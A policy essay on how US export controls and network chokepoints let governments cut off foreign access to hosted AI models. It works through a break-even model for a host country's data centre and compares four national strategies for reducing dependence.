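In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) look at whole networks instead of pairs of partners. Companies tend to join the network that already has the most members, because it is the most useful. Money and information therefore flow through a few hubs, most of them in the United States and other rich countries. Businesses build these hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over one can use it against other countries.

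A government that controls a network hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government needs suitable laws and agencies as well as control of the hub. The United States and its allies could do both in international bank messaging, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

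Export-control law now lets Washington cut off foreign access to AI models that run on American companies' machines, as the order of 12 June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Anthropic had to shut out even its own foreign employees. Washington can also restrict access without an order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited an early release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026).

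The same article predicts that the US government will let countries use different versions of the same American model. Some would get it later, or with fewer abilities and closer monitoring. The United States has long sold allies weaker versions of its weapons, but a supplier can change a hosted model at any time, whereas a fighter aircraft stays largely the same after delivery. For now, Anthropic sells its latest general model, Fable 5.2, worldwide.

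Washington is gaining information as well, since its November 2026 rule requires data centres and chip sellers to investigate their customers' owners.

Under the theory, the United States has the advantage in advanced chips and hosted models, and China has it in gallium and refined rare earths. Despite ASML's monopoly, the Dutch government shares control of its chokepoint with the United States, because American rules also cover some chip-making equipment produced abroad with American technology, as Brookings notes.

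Downloaded models are the main exception, because a copy on a local machine runs without going through any hub. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes requests to many developers' models, but large companies often buy directly from developers, so the Chinese share of all AI use is probably much lower. China may also become a less open supplier. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models.

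### How much risk a data centre can bear

A hypothetical example shows how the risk of a cut-off affects an investment. A host country spends $10 billion on a data centre that earns $2 billion a year after all running costs, including replacement chips. The centre has no resale value. The host discounts future income at 8 per cent a year, so it values $1.08 next year the same as $1 today. Each year there is a chance q that the supplier will withdraw for good, which would end the income.

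Discounting and the risk of a cut-off both reduce the value of future income, so they add together. If the income would otherwise continue indefinitely, its expected value is:

2 ÷ (0.08 + q)

Without any risk, the income is worth 25. At a risk of 5 per cent a year it is worth about 15.4. The host breaks even when the income is worth what the centre cost:

2 ÷ (0.08 + q) = 10, so q = 0.12

The host therefore breaks even at a cut-off risk of 12 per cent a year, which means losing access after about eight years on average. At 20 per cent, the centre is worth 7.1 and the host loses almost 3. If the centre could earn for only ten years even with a reliable supplier, the break-even risk would fall to about 8 per cent.

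Now suppose the host could sell the building, grid connection and used chips for an amount S after a cut-off. The expected value becomes:

(2 + qS) ÷ (0.08 + q)

Setting this equal to 10 gives a break-even risk of:

q = 1.2 ÷ (10 − S)

With a resale value of 4, the host can bear a risk of 20 per cent.

A second supplier has a similar effect. If it let the centre go on earning 0.4 a year, a fifth as much as before, those earnings would be worth 0.4 ÷ 0.08 = 5 at the time of the cut-off. The break-even risk would then double to 24 per cent.

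| What the host has after a cut-off | Value at that time | Break-even risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12% |
| Resale value of 4 | 4 | 20% |
| Reliable second supplier, earning 0.4 a year | 5 | 24% |
| Second supplier earning 0.4 a year, with its own 12% risk of withdrawing | 2 | 15% |
| Reliable second supplier, earning 0.8 a year | 10 | Breaks even at any risk |

A host country's second supplier must be able to keep supplying it when the first stops. Having two American suppliers protects the host if one company fails or raises its prices, but a US government order could stop both at once.

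A supplier can also profit from the threat of withdrawal without carrying it out. A host with no alternative would keep operating for almost any income, so the supplier could raise its prices until it took nearly all of the 2 a year. If the host could earn 0.8 with someone else, it would refuse anything less and still recover its investment.

Short interruptions would cost the host much less. The June 2026 order lasted 18 days, and losing income for that long would cost the host about 1 per cent of its investment. But the centre's customers could lose much more, particularly a hospital or bank with no substitute ready.

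### Four strategies

A country's best strategy depends partly on how the leading countries, the United States and China, treat AI. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, considers three possibilities. If both guard AI as a weapon, other countries need a patron and must be indispensable and trustworthy. If both sell it as a commodity like oil, a country mainly needs a source of income and can trade with either. If the United States guards its best models while China sells cheaply, countries must choose between expensive access to frontier AI and cheaper access to less advanced AI.

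The US government has since both expanded and restricted access, approving chip sales to China and then blocking foreigners from using an American model. A country would therefore be unwise to plan for only one of these, and many will combine strategies.

| Strategy | Best case | Main cost | Who is trying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with one leader | Early access on written terms | Little room for manoeuvre if the leader's priorities change | United Arab Emirates |
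| Joint action | Enough shared money and demand to bargain | Slow decisions and possible American retaliation | European Union members |
| Brokerage between rivals | Business with both leaders and some influence on shared rules | Suspicion from both | Singapore |
| Selective self-reliance | Essential services survive a cut-off | Extra expense for weaker systems | Japan |

Chatham House, a think tank in London, recommends "informed dependence" for countries that align with one leader. Under this approach, a government would put the partners' obligations in writing, including guarantees of access and the conditions for suspending them. It would also retain enough experts of its own to evaluate foreign systems, and keep the option to leave. Chatham House presents the UAE as a country that aligned with bargaining power, because it had capital and energy to offer.

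Chicago Policy Review recommends that Washington tell its allies what determines their level of access, when officials can restrict it, and how the United States will protect them from a sudden withdrawal. In return, allies with the best access would adopt common security standards, report incidents and limit what they pass on to others. The UAE's published terms fall well short of this advice. G42's exemption from licensing is due to expire in April 2027, and the Commerce Department can change the rule before then. Clear terms on withdrawal would probably be worth more to a host country than a larger allowance of chips.

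Joint action appeals to countries that want to depend less on one government. Brookings suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea use their public spending to create a shared market for AI in factories, hospitals and power grids. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1 per cent of this would create €20 billion of demand, twice the public money on offer for Europe's planned AI gigafactories.

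Europe has both a good and a bad precedent for a joint AI effort. In the good one, the aircraft maker Airbus, a company was responsible for delivery and customers placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a project for a shared European cloud, had a standards association but little capital, and no single party had to deliver a product. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Brookings expects an AI effort to need several hundred billion dollars, while the likely European and national sources could provide tens of billions. It also warns that the United States might respond by attaching conditions to chip licences.

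*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) examines countries that deal with both the United States and China. Singapore works with American, Chinese and European partners on separate projects and writes AI auditing rules that companies from different countries can follow. Outsiders can't see how a model reaches its answers, so Tran expects trusted auditors to gain influence. India tries to shape the rules for AI more broadly, and used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift the discussion of AI towards economic development.

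Brokers remain exposed, however, as the November 2026 rule showed in Singapore's case. South Korea had waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix send American equipment to their factories in China. The Commerce Department revoked these in August 2025, effective at the end of the year, and then replaced them with annual approvals, which gave the companies time to plan but require them to reapply every year. Tran also acknowledges that the study doesn't show a direct link between a country's position in the network and its influence.

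The leading countries may give brokers less freedom in future. Brookings notes that Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and China's new AI organisation, a combination that the State Department's draft letter would rule out.

Selective self-reliance means building a few systems at home and importing the rest. Japan uses American chips and cloud services but invests in Japanese-language models for government work. Chatham House recommends self-reliance for defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive public services. A paper by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain gives similar advice, according to Digital Watch's *WEF paper warns of widening AI investment gap*. The paper estimates that the United States and China take about 65 per cent of global investment in the AI value chain.

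South Korea is trying this on a larger scale, with a national growth fund of 100 trillion won that will partly support Korean models. According to figures its science ministry published, the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. That is a good result for a country of its size, though Brookings considers the Korean models weaker than the leaders' best. Japan and South Korea both still need Nvidia's chips, so a domestic model protects them if a foreign developer withdraws access, but much less if hardware exports are banned.

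### Which protections have faced a real cut-off

Several of the usual protections have faced a real cut-off, but mostly outside AI.

| Protection | Has a real cut-off tested it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long contract | Yes | Slow compensation or quick restoration, depending on the case |
| Stockpile | Yes, for chips and chemicals | Bought time |
| Local copy of a model | Only indirectly | The June 2026 order did not reach downloaded models |
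| Mutual investment | Yes, for nuclear fuel | Iran's stake in the French plant Eurodif did not secure deliveries |
| Scarce supplies of one's own | Yes, by China | Helped to end American restrictions |
| Collective purchasing | Not for AI | Unknown |

Long contracts work best when a supplier wants to keep its customers' business and a court can make it deliver. Klein and colleagues describe how, in the 1970s, the American company Westinghouse cancelled contracts to supply uranium, claiming they had become commercially impossible to fulfil. Its customers were still in court nearly three years later. A power company could seek damages for the extra cost of fuel, but it still had to find uranium in the meantime.

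In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned Indian refiner, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. Microsoft has a large business in India, which gives it good reason to avoid a court case there.

A contract protects a customer least when the supplier's own government orders the cut-off. No customer could have required Anthropic to break American law in June 2026. A country that wants protection against an export order therefore needs a promise from the American government as well as from the company. American officials would probably still insist on a national security exception.

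Stockpiles can give a buyer time to find another supplier. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in making chips and displays. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running with existing stocks, supplies from elsewhere and more Korean production. Huawei built up a large stock of chips before American rules cut off its supply from TSMC in September 2020, but it had no equally good replacement for TSMC. Its income from consumer products fell by about half in 2021, although the sale of its Honor phone brand caused part of the drop.

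Brookings proposes joint stockpiles of AI chips for Japan, South Korea and Europe. This would be expensive, because unused chips lose value and earn nothing. It would make more sense for most countries to use the chips and keep some spare parts. Chips a country already has can keep working after new sales are restricted, as they did in China when the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

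A local copy of a model is the equivalent of a stockpile. Chatham House considers foreign open models much better than foreign closed ones for public-interest projects, although users may still depend on the developer for improvements. The June order did not test how well a national service could switch to a local copy, because many of Anthropic's customers could use one of its older models instead.

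Even that switch required preparation because, as Greenberg Traurig pointed out, some companies' software may adopt the newest model automatically. An engineer has to find software set up this way before an emergency. A copy of Qwen stored in Nairobi is also of little use to a hospital until someone connects it to the hospital's software.

Mutual investment gives companies in the leading country a reason to oppose a cut-off. American companies would run 200,000 of Qatar's 300,000 chips, so a ban on all deliveries would hurt them as well as Qatar. But the US government can exempt its own companies, as it did in the November rule. American investment may therefore keep a site in Qatar open without protecting the state company QAI.

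A country can more strongly deter others from cutting off its access if it controls scarce supplies they need. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China while China was limiting rare-earth exports. The United States lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed to approve more of those exports. The Netherlands or South Korea might not get the same result by withholding lithography machines or memory chips, because China's huge economy made it better able to withstand retaliation.

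Using such a threat also encourages customers to find other suppliers. Chicago Policy Review argues that the more the United States depends on a foreign company, the more it will want to make the product at home. A scarce supply may be most useful before any dispute, and Chatham House recommends exchanging it for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. South Korea, for instance, could offer American companies priority in memory deliveries in return for a minimum level of model access. Chatham House thinks energy may give other countries their greatest leverage. But energy is easier to replace than ASML's machines, because a developer can build its next data centre in another country with cheap power.

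Countries that buy together could get lower prices and contracts that make it easier to change supplier. Buying together would not have kept Fable 5 running for them in June 2026, because the order applied to all foreign nationals, so every member of the group would have lost access that evening. But a group's orders could help pay for a second supplier outside American control. In the data centre example, having a second supplier doubled the risk the host could bear, even if the host could earn only a fifth of its former income using it.
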